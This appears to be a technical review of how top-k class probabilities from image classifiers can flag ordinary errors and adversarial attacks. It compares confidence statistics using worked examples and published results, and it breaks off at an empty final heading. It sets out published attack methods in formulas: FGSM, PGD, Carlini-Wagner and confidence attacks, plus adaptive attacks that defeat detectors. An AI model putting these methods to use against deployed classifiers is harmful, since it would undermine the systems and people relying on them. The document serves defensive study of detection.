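# Top-k class probabilities as a signal of errors and attacks in image classifiers

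## How a classifier produces ranked probabilities, and what can go wrong

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. It might label a scanned digit as one of ten numerals, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and compute a probability for every class on the list for each image. People who build systems around classifiers use the largest few of these probabilities to judge whether to trust the prediction. For example, an inspection camera may act on a prediction with a probability of 0.98, but send an image to a human inspector if the top two probabilities are 0.41 and 0.39. Some researchers also check the top probabilities for signs that somebody has tampered with the image.

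A top-k statistic is any single number computed from the k highest probabilities a classifier assigns to an image, or from the raw scores behind them. These statistics require almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already produced the probabilities and scores. Their reliability depends on what has gone wrong, since an ordinary error and a deliberate attack can produce very different top-k values.

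### From pixels to ranked probabilities

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, supplies 150,528 of them, one for each of three colours at every pixel. Layer after layer of arithmetic reduces this list to one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no unit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, class i receives

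p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponentials are all positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to one.

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might produce logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 69.5, gives probabilities of 0.786 for cat, 0.175 for dog and 0.039 for fox. Sorted from highest to lowest, these are the ranked probabilities p1, p2 and p3. The top-ranked class is the predicted label. Its probability, p1, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is what most authors mean by the classifier's "confidence". The margin, p1 minus p2, is 0.61 here, and the logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, is 1.5.

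The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. The ratio of p1 to p2, here about 4.5, is always the exponential of the logit margin. The scale of the logits does matter. If the network produced 8, 5 and 2 for the same photograph, the order would stay the same but p1 would rise from 0.786 to 0.950. A high p1 may therefore partly reflect the scale of the network's logits, and it need not match how often the network is right (the question of calibration). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They also found that wrong predictions tend to have lower top probabilities than right ones, so the top probability can be useful for sorting images even when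 it is a poor estimate of the chance of being right.

### Errors, adversarial examples and confidence attacks

Suppose the animal in the photograph is really a dog. The classifier has made an ordinary error, without any interference, and the three probabilities are the same as they would be for a real cat that was moderately easy to classify. Misclassification detection, which means ranking or flagging predictions by how likely they are to be wrong without knowing the true label, therefore has to rely on tendencies across many images. An out-of-distribution input differs from an ordinary error because the image comes from a different source than the training data. If the image is a photograph of a truck, for example, the list may not contain a right answer.

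An adversarial example is an image that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. A confidence attack makes a similar change but keeps the predicted label and alters only its confidence. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents such an attack, designed to lower the confidence of correct predictions and raise that of wrong ones. An operator who monitors accuracy would see nothing unusual, because the labels do not change. The change to the image can also be smaller than in an ordinary attack, because it does not have to move the image across the boundary between two classes.

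Invented logits for the same photograph, this time of a real cat, show what each attack might do to the output:

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | cat |
| Adversarial example | 3.0, 4.5, 1.0 | 0.178, 0.798, 0.024 | dog |
| Confidence attack | 2.7, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.500, 0.409, 0.091 | cat |

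After sorting, the first two rows are almost the same: 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 against 0.798, 0.178, 0.024. A detector that uses only the sorted values would have little basis for telling them apart. The third row looks different from the first, but a deployed detector wouldn't have the first row for comparison, and many untouched photographs give a top probability of 0.5. Detection from top-k statistics can work only if real attacks leave patterns that are rare among untouched images, and whether they do depends heavily on how the attacker alters the image.

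### How attackers make adversarial examples

Attackers work within a perturbation budget, the largest change they may make to an image, as measured by a norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. Most budgets in the detection literature use L∞ and are written as fractions of 255, the number of steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary image file. At 8/255, an attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to eight steps.

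Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that is large when the true class receives a low probability. An attacker can run the same machinery the other way, holding the network fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

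x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its true label, L the loss and ε the budget. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The method keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and his colleagues explained why such small steps have such a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. For the 150,528 values of the photograph above, an ε of 1/255 and an average weight of 0.01 would give a shift of about 5.9, several times the logit margin of 1.5. Real networks are not linear, but the experiments suggested that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small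 colour pictures in ten classes, the method raised one network's error rate to 87%. The wrong labels received an average probability of 96.6%, which suggested that low confidence might not be a reliable sign of an attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π pulls the image back whenever a step takes it outside. With an L∞ budget, Π clips each value to the allowed range. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has been the standard test since.

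PGD's extra steps make it succeed more often than FGSM. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, attacked standard classifiers on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, at a budget of 4/255. Against ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, FGSM succeeded 92.9% of the time and 20-step PGD every time. Against ViT-B, a vision transformer, the figures were 64.5% and 99.7%. Random noise of the same size succeeded much less often except at large budgets, even though Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random changes per image and counted an image as misclassified if any one of them produced a wrong label. Adversarial examples therefore differ from ordinary errors on slightly noisy pictures, and there is no strong reason to expect a detector built for one to catch the other.

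FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that achieves it. In its L2 form, with a target class t chosen by the attacker, it searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ, −κ ),

where the logits are those of the altered image. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit catches up with its strongest rival, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. The attacker repeats the search for different values of the constant c and keeps the best result. An attacker who wants any wrong label at all (an untargeted attack) can run the search for every class and take the closest result.

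The attacker can use κ to set the logit margin between the target class and its closest rival, which directly affects top-k statistics. At κ = 0, the search can stop as soon as the target overtakes its rival, so p1 and p2 end up nearly equal. At κ = 1.5, the attacker would require the same logit margin as in the cat photograph above. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it often produces a large margin, with the wrong class's probability close to one.

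### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the replies, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Black-box attacks fall into two kinds, depending on whether the replies include confidence scores or only the final label. A service that publishes its ranked probabilities therefore gives attackers useful information. Attackers can also build a substitute model and alter images to fool it, and these images often fool the real model too.

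For a detector, how much the attacker knows about the detector itself matters more. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three kinds of attacker. The first knows the classifier but is unaware of any detector. The second also knows what kind of detector is in use and how it was trained, but doesn't have the trained detector. The third knows both the classifier and the detector completely. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is an adaptive attack.

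One detector in their study, a network with an extra output class for adversarial images, caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When the researchers attacked the network and its extra class together, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. A good result against an unaware attacker is therefore a minimum requirement, and NIST asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks before anyone relies on a defence.

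Real attackers sometimes use much cruder methods than this. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends images it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, researchers found 100 adversarial examples made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than with gradients. Low confidence can therefore flag some tampering in practice, but the researchers examined only the uncertain images, so their count doesn't include any altered images that the system accepted with high confidence.

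### How researchers score detectors

A detector computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad cases (errors or attacks) that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases that do. Moving the threshold to catch more bad cases also produces more false alarms, so neither rate means much alone. On CIFAR-10, the detectors that Carlini and Wagner trained to recognise adversarial images reached a detection rate of 70% only at a false alarm rate of 40%. If 100 out of 10,000 incoming images were attacks, such a detector would catch 70 of them and raise 3,960 false alarms from the other 9,900.

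To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three right predictions have top probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones have 0.70 and 0.40. The right prediction has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC of MSP is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that either group can count as positive, as long as the sign of the score changes along with the labels. The AUROC also ignores how rare the bad cases are, so it would not reflect the 3,960 false alarms.

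An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score more often ranks good cases as more suspicious than bad ones. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) used MSP to separate untouched images from attacked ones on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attacker used PGD and ignored the detector. With high confidence taken, as usual, to indicate an untouched image, the AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the attacked image had the higher confidence in nearly 98% of pairs of one attacked and one untouched image.

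A score's direction has to be fixed before the test, and no single direction of MSP works for both ordinary errors and PGD. Treating very high confidence as the alarm would give an AUROC of 0.977 against PGD. But on the same classifiers, low MSP identified wrong predictions on untouched images with an AUROC of 0.920, so the reversed score would get only 0.080 there. The reversed score would also fail against an attacker who aims for moderate confidence.

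Many systems use confidence to decide which images to answer at all, and selective risk is a more natural measure for them. In selective classification, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and passes the other images on. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with MSP as the confidence. The risk is about 5% at full coverage and about 0.5% at a coverage of 0.8. On a test set of 10,000 images, that means roughly 500 errors if the system answers everything and 40 if it answers 8,000. People would then have to handle the other 2,000 images, of which the network classified about 460 incorrectly and 1,540 correctly.

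The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is the average selective risk, so lower is better. Unlike the AUROC, the AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. In tests by Kalita and Singh on four convolutional networks, MSP had almost the same AUROC on CIFAR-10 (0.883) as on a set of landscape and street scenes (0.892). But its AURC was about twice as high on CIFAR-10 (0.029 versus 0.014), largely because the networks made more errors there.

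The curve also shows how much damage is possible even when no predicted label changes. Galil and El-Yaniv calculate the worst case for EfficientNetB0, a compact network, on ImageNet. If every wrong prediction had higher confidence than every right one, a user who set the threshold for a coverage of 0.22 would receive only errors. The risk at full coverage would be unchanged, because it is the classifier's error rate.

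## The statistics and where they disagree

At least eight common statistics reduce a classifier's output for one image to a single number. The table gives their formulas and their values for the cat photograph, whose ranked probabilities were 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. K is the number of classes, and z(1) and z(2) are the two highest logits.

| Statistic | Formula | Cat photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
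| MSP | p1 | 0.786 |
| Margin | p1 − p2 | 0.610 |
| Ratio | p1 / p2 | 4.48 |
| Logit margin | z(1) − z(2) | 1.50 |
| Three-class margin | p1 − (p2 + p3)/2 | 0.678 |
| Top-k spread | √( [(p1 − m)² + … + (pk − m)²] / k ), where m is the mean of p1 to pk | 0.325 (k = 3) |
| Sum of squares | p1² + p2² + … + pK² | 0.649 |
| Entropy | −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + … + pK ln pK) | 0.622 nats |

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. For the other seven statistics, a higher value means more confidence. The sign of a published formula does not always match its name. *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution* (De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) lists MSP, the margin and "negative entropy" as the prevalent measures of confidence, but its formula for negative entropy is entropy itself.

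*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) bases a misclassification detector on the sum of squares, g. The derivation starts from someone picking a label at random, using the classifier's probabilities as the odds, instead of taking the top class. If the probabilities were right, the pick would be wrong with probability 1 − g. For the cat photograph this is 0.351, whereas the top class would be wrong with probability 0.214. The detector rejects a prediction when 1 − g is greater than γ·g, for a constant γ that the user chooses, or equivalently when g is below 1/(1 + γ). Other authors call 1 − g the Gini index, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists −ln g as "collision entropy". All of these rank images identically.

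DOCTOR has a second version that uses p1 in place of g. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that this version is a threshold on MSP. Granese and colleagues had reported different results for the two, and Cattelan and Silva suspect that numerical imprecision and a limited number of thresholds caused the difference.

A score computed from logits can change even when the probabilities don't. Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022), in *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network*, divide the logit margin by the absolute value of the sum of the top two logits. For the cat photograph this gives 1.5/6.5, or 0.23. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged but reduce the score to 0.06. The score can also exceed 1, since logits of 2 and −1 would give 3, although the paper states that it always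 lies between 0 and 1. Taha and his colleagues also found that thresholds did not carry over between models. The threshold that let through 10% of the errors was 0.99 for a text model and 0.78 for an image classifier with the same overall performance.

### Statistics that rank images alike

The softmax divides p1 and p2 by the same sum, which cancels in their ratio, so ln(p1/p2) equals the logit margin, z(1) − z(2). The ratio and the logit margin therefore rank images in the same order. Anyone who receives only the probabilities can recover the logit margin, unless p2 is so small that the software has rounded it to zero.

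At k = 2, the top-k spread is half the margin. The mean of p1 and p2 lies halfway between them, so each value is (p1 − p2)/2 away from it, and this distance is the standard deviation. Some software divides by k − 1 instead of k, which gives the margin divided by √2 but ranks images in the same order. The same is true of logits.

At the other extreme, k = K, the spread covers every class. The probabilities then add up to one and their mean is 1/K, so their variance is g/K − 1/K². Since K is fixed, the variance depends only on g and increases with it, so the spread ranks images exactly as the sum of squares does. Raising k from 2 to K therefore changes the ranking, step by step, from the one the margin gives to the one the sum of squares gives.

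With only two classes, the choice of statistic doesn't affect the ranking. Since p2 = 1 − p1, the margin is 2·p1 − 1, the ratio is p1/(1 − p1) and the sum of squares is (1 + margin²)/2. These all rise steadily as p1 goes from 0.5 to 1, while entropy falls steadily. The three-class margin doesn't apply because it needs a third class. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) approximates two-class entropy as ln 2 − margin²/2. The approximation is very close when the two classes are nearly tied. At p1 = 0.6, the exact and approximate values both round to 0.673, but at p1 = 1 the approximation gives 0.193 instead of zero.

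### Two outputs with the same top probability

With more classes, the statistics can disagree. *Useful Confidence Measures* (Yona, Feder and Laish, 2022) gives an example with ten classes. In output A, the top two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other eight have zero. In output B, the top class has 0.9 and the other nine have 0.0111 each.

| Statistic | A | B | More confident output |
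| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.900 | 0.900 | tie |
| Margin | 0.800 | 0.889 | B |
| Ratio | 9 | 81 | B |
| Logit margin | 2.20 | 4.39 | B |
| Three-class margin | 0.850 | 0.889 | B |
| Top-5 spread | 0.352 | 0.356 | B |
| Sum of squares | 0.820 | 0.811 | A |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.545 | A |

The margins and the ratio compare the top class with the next most probable classes, and B has no strong runner-up. Entropy and the sum of squares measure how concentrated the whole distribution is, and A puts all its probability on two classes. The difference is much larger for entropy because squaring brings small probabilities close to zero. The 0.1 outside the top class adds 0.010 to the sum of squares in A and 0.001 in B, but it adds 0.230 to the entropy in A and 0.450 in B.

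Whether A or B has the larger top-k spread depends on k. B's is larger for k from 2 to 7, and A's is larger for k from 8 to 10. Using logits instead of probabilities can also reverse the order. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so suppose the eight zeros in A are really 0.000001. The top-5 spread of the logits is then 6.2 for A and 1.8 for B, largely because three of A's top five classes have probabilities near zero and therefore very low logits.

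Even the tie in MSP depends on the scale of the logits, which users can change by dividing every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. At T = 0.5, which doubles the logits, p1 becomes 0.988 for A and 0.999 for B. At T = 2, it becomes 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B. Changing the temperature doesn't affect how the logit margin ranks images, because it divides every image's margin by the same number. Cattelan and Silva show that MSP at a very low temperature ranks images almost as the logit margin does, because the contributions of all classes below the top two shrink fastest.

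### Which ranking to use

Yona and colleagues, who tested these measures on text classifiers, suggest that A should probably count as more confident because the classifier is choosing between two concrete options in A, while B offers no clear alternative to the top class. But the lack of a clear alternative seems at least as good a reason to trust B. Which one should count as more confident depends on what the number is used for.

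If the probabilities are accurate and the user cares only about whether the label is right, the two predictions should tie, because both are wrong 10% of the time. Cattelan and Silva cite the general result, known as Chow's rule, that no other score is better than MSP for deciding which predictions to accept when the probabilities are exact and all errors are equally serious.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive measures of uncertainty from a user's expected loss, so different losses lead to different statistics. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its expected value is 1 − p1. The Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Its expected value is 1 − g. The log loss is −ln of the classifier's probability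 for the true class, and its expected value is the entropy. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) derives the same three results.

The expected zero-one loss is 0.100 for both A and B, but the expected Brier loss is 0.180 for A and 0.189 for B, and the expected log loss is 0.325 for A and 0.545 for B. Hofman and colleagues conclude that a system which answers only some images should rank them with the measure that matches the loss used to judge it. An operator who counts wrong labels should therefore use MSP. Entropy makes more sense when somebody will also use the other probabilities. For example, if a human inspector saw the top two classes for each uncertain image, the right class would always be among them for A, but only 91% of the time for B.

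The sum of squares, g, still limits how likely an error can be. Granese and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, the chance of an error lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g. The range is 0.094 to 0.180 for A and 0.099 to 0.189 for B, and both contain the true value of 0.1. When the probabilities are inexact, the range widens with their distance from the true probabilities.

The margins instead measure how easily the label could change. In A, the second class would overtake the first if its logit rose by 2.2, while in B any other class would need a rise of 4.4. The last layer of a typical network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the same internal features. Measured in those features, the distance to the boundary between the top two classes is the logit margin divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding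 Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that trained networks have weight vectors of similar length, pointing in roughly evenly spaced directions. The divisor is then similar for most pairs of classes, so the logit margin is a fair guide to this distance, although related classes such as dog breeds are exceptions. The margin is a much poorer guide to the distance in pixels, because the earlier layers can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features.

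The logit margin can also be the better choice when the probabilities are inaccurate. Cattelan and Silva describe classifiers that give too much probability to the least likely classes, which produces outputs like B. They suspect the cause is training with softened labels, where an image counts as, say, 90% cat instead of 100%. The 0.1 spread over nine classes may then reflect the training method rather than doubt about the image, and the logit margin is mostly unaffected by it. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large ImageNet classifier, the logit margin separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.689 for entropy. For VGG16, an older network, entropy was slightly better, at 0.856 against 0.848, so the same output can call for different treatment depending on which network produced it.

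For out-of-distribution images, the evidence favours statistics that use more of the distribution. In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) propose a score similar to entropy but more sensitive, the sum of pᵞ(1 − p)ᵞ over the top classes, with γ = 0.1. On four ImageNet classifiers and four collections of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 0.812 for MSP, 0.826 for entropy and 0.858 for GEN. However, one network's probabilities may not be the best source for this task. In tests by Hofman and colleagues, the best measure was mutual information, which measures how much several networks disagree about the same image.

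### How many classes to include

A thousand-class classifier might give 0.2 to each of five classes and zero to the rest, or 0.001 to every class. The first output narrows the choice to five candidates, while the second gives no information about the class. The top-5 spread, margin, logit margin and three-class margin are zero for both. MSP separates the two outputs (0.2 and 0.001), as does entropy (1.61 and 6.91 nats). The simplest remedy is to record the total probability of the top five along with their spread, since the total is 1 for the first output and 0.005 for the second.

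Rescaling the top k probabilities so that they add up to one discards the total probability of the other classes. For example, if the top five probabilities are 0.40, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the other 995 classes share 0.50. Rescaling turns the five into 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, which could equally have come from an output that gave the other classes zero probability. Applying the softmax to only the top five logits has the same effect. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio or the logit margin, because it multiplies p1 and p2 by the same number.

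Some statistics can be estimated from far fewer classes than others. In the example above, the 0.50 of probability outside the top five could be spread over 50 classes at 0.01 each, or evenly over all 995 remaining classes. The sum of squares would be 0.169 in the first case and 0.164 in the second, because it depends almost entirely on the top five. Entropy would be 3.0 nats in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Users of a service that returns only five probabilities can therefore estimate the sum of squares well, but entropy only poorly.

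Including every class can also make a score worse. With γ = 0.1, the GEN score of output A is 1.57 if the eight zeros are exact. If each is instead 0.000001, together they add 2.01, more than the top two classes combined. With a thousand classes, tiny and mostly random differences between negligible probabilities could decide the ranking. Liu and colleagues therefore used only the highest probabilities, and found that the top 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were enough. They chose this number on the same image collections as their main comparison, but GEN also did best on two further collections. Some other scores improved when they left out the lowest logits, though the best fraction differed.

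Setting k to 10% of the classes can't be a general rule, because with ten classes it would leave only p1. With few classes, there is little reason to leave any out, because each can be a serious alternative. With hundreds of classes or more, k should be large enough to include the plausible alternatives (a classifier with 120 dog breeds may need more than five) and small enough to exclude the noise. The best k also depends on the statistic and the purpose, so it is safest to choose it on held-out labelled images and then keep it fixed. Thresholds for the top-k spread do not carry over from one k to another, because the largest possible spread is √(k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 at k = 2, 0.4 at k = 5 and about 0.1 at k = 100.

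### Which classes hold the probability

None of the eight statistics depends on which class each probability belongs to. Each statistic has the same value for an output of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog as for one of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck, although a classifier is much more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a truck. This limits their usefulness for detecting errors and also attacks, where an unusual runner-up might be a clue.

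Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, address this by giving each pair of classes a weight. For every two classes i and j, they multiply the two probabilities and the weight d(i, j) together, then add up the results to get the score. If all the weights are 1, the score is 1 − g, the quantity DOCTOR uses. With invented weights of 1 for cat and dog and 0.2 for cat and truck, the first output above would score 0.42 and the second 0.084, so the first would count as more likely to be wrong.

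The method learns the weights from past predictions. It gives a pair of classes a high weight if the two tend to share probability when the classifier is wrong but not when it is right. Dadalto and colleagues needed hundreds to a few thousand labelled predictions for their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and a thousand form 499,500. With a thousand classes, a few thousand predictions would contain little information about most pairs.

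## Detecting ordinary misclassifications

Top-k statistics should help detect ordinary errors because images near the decision boundary between two classes are more likely to be misclassified than images far from any boundary. Images near a boundary are often ambiguous, such as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, and a slightly different pose or light could have put them on the other side. Their top two logits are also nearly equal, so p1 and p2 are close. Low values of p1 and small margins should therefore be more common among errors than among correct predictions.

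In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) tested part of this argument by estimating how much an image's pixels must change before the predicted label changes. For a ResNet18, the median change was about five times as large for correct predictions as for wrong ones. But the two groups overlapped considerably, and the size of the change separated them with an AUROC of only 0.83.

The main exception is errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. A dog that looks a lot like a cat may fall far from the boundary, on the cat side, and get a p1 of 0.99. Such errors occur even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a classifier gives 9,000 images a p1 of 0.99 and another 1,000 a p1 of 0.60. It would make 90 errors in the first group and 400 in the second. Almost a fifth of all the errors would then have a p1 of 0.99, and no threshold on p1 could separate them from the 8,910 correct predictions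 with the same value.

### Early measurements

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) alone separates correct from incorrect predictions, and researchers still use MSP as the baseline for new scores. Their image tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as well as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC of MSP | Average p1 of wrong predictions |
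| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The ranking was good, but a threshold that sounds cautious can still fail. The errors on CIFAR-10 had an average p1 of 0.80 (last column), so at least 60% of them must have had a p1 of 0.5 or more, and a rule that rejected only predictions below 0.5 would have missed most of them. False alarms were also common. On CIFAR-10, the precision of the alarms (the share of flagged predictions that were wrong) averaged only 43% over the possible thresholds, compared with 5% for random flagging.

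Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution as a score, which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all K classes. Its results closely followed those of MSP. This divergence is ln K minus the entropy, so it ranks images exactly as entropy does, and the test was early evidence that entropy adds little to MSP.

Taha and colleagues compared their normalised logit margin, described above, with the kurtosis of all the logits. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the logits' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when one logit lies far from the rest, which they took as a sign that the model clearly favoured one class. They tested both scores on 17 text models, and also tested the logit margin on three image classifiers that told cats from dogs. With thresholds meant to give 95% accuracy,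 the normalised logit margin kept 65% of predictions on average, with an accuracy of 0.94 (measured as an F-score). Kurtosis kept 48%, with an accuracy of 0.91.

Kurtosis has weaknesses as a measure of confidence. It doesn't change when every logit changes sign, so with ten classes it reaches its maximum of 8.1 both when one class is far above nine equal ones and when one class is far below nine tied for first place. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 have a kurtosis of 1.5, as do logits of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, although p1 is 0.79 for the first set and 0.38 for the second. With two classes kurtosis always equals 1, which is why Taha and his colleagues couldn't use it on the image classifiers.

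The best of those image classifiers had an accuracy of 0.92 on all images. The threshold for 95% kept 90% of its predictions and raised the accuracy to 0.96, while the threshold for 99% kept 82% but reached only 0.97. The paper does not compare its method with MSP. With two classes, the plain logit margin and MSP rank images identically, so these image tests could not have shown a benefit from using the second-highest class.

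### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva ran a much broader comparison in 2023, on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. To compare networks of different accuracy, they rescaled the AURC so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Neither entropy nor the sum of squares improved on MSP by more than 0.01 for any network. The average gain was 0.020 for the margin and 0.055 for the logit margin. These averages count losses as zero, assuming that an operator would check the scores on labelled images and keep MSP wherever it did better.

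The results varied greatly between networks. The last column of the table shows a proposed repaired score. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Network | MSP | Logit margin | Repaired score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.223 | 0.259 | 0.240 |
| VGG16 | 0.184 | 0.205 | 0.202 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.191 | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.212 | 0.201 | 0.176 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.298 | 0.176 | 0.165 |
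| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.301 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 0.440 | 0.194 | 0.169 |

MSP did best on the three older networks, and the logit margin beat it on all the newer ones. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.799 for the margin, 0.773 for MSP and 0.767 for the sum of squares. On VGG16, MSP came first with 0.866, 0.018 ahead of the logit margin. The possible gain from switching from MSP to the logit margin was therefore much larger than the possible loss.

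More accurate classifiers were not always better at ranking their predictions by confidence. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, found a vision transformer that was right 99% of the time on the 47% of images it was most confident about. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach even 95% on any share of its most confident predictions.

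Cattelan and Silva's results pointed to underconfidence as the cause of the poor rankings, although they had expected overconfidence. Networks tended to rank their errors well if they gave many images a p1 close to one, and badly if their values were more moderate. Correcting the calibration was not enough to fix the rankings. The temperature that best fitted the probabilities to the labels gave an average gain of 0.037, while one chosen to improve the ranking gave 0.058.

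The repaired score uses only the logits. It subtracts their mean μ from each logit, divides by a norm and takes the highest result:

score = (z(1) − μ) / (|z₁ − μ|ᵖ + … + |z_K − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The exponent p, which is not a probability here, is usually 5 or 6 for the networks that benefit. Raising the logits to such a high power makes the small ones almost irrelevant. Suppose that a thousand-class network gives one image logits of 8 and 2 for the top two classes and zero for the other 998. The top class is far ahead, but the 998 classes with zero logits together receive a quarter of the probability, so p1 is only 0.75. A second image has top logits of 10 and 8.5, and the rest are again zero. MSP ranks this image higher, at 0.79, even though its top two logits are much closer. With p = 5, the repaired score reverses the order, giving almost exactly 1 for the first image and 0.93 for the second.

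Some form of repair helped 58 of the 84 networks. Choosing p took fewer than 500 labelled images, or less than one for every two classes. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold on MSP could reduce the error rate to 2%, but a threshold on the repaired score did so while still accepting predictions for 55% of images. Once Cattelan and Silva had normalised the logits, the choice of statistic hardly mattered. The average gain was between 0.066 and 0.069 for MSP, the margin, entropy, the sum of squares and the highest logit.

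### Newer comparisons

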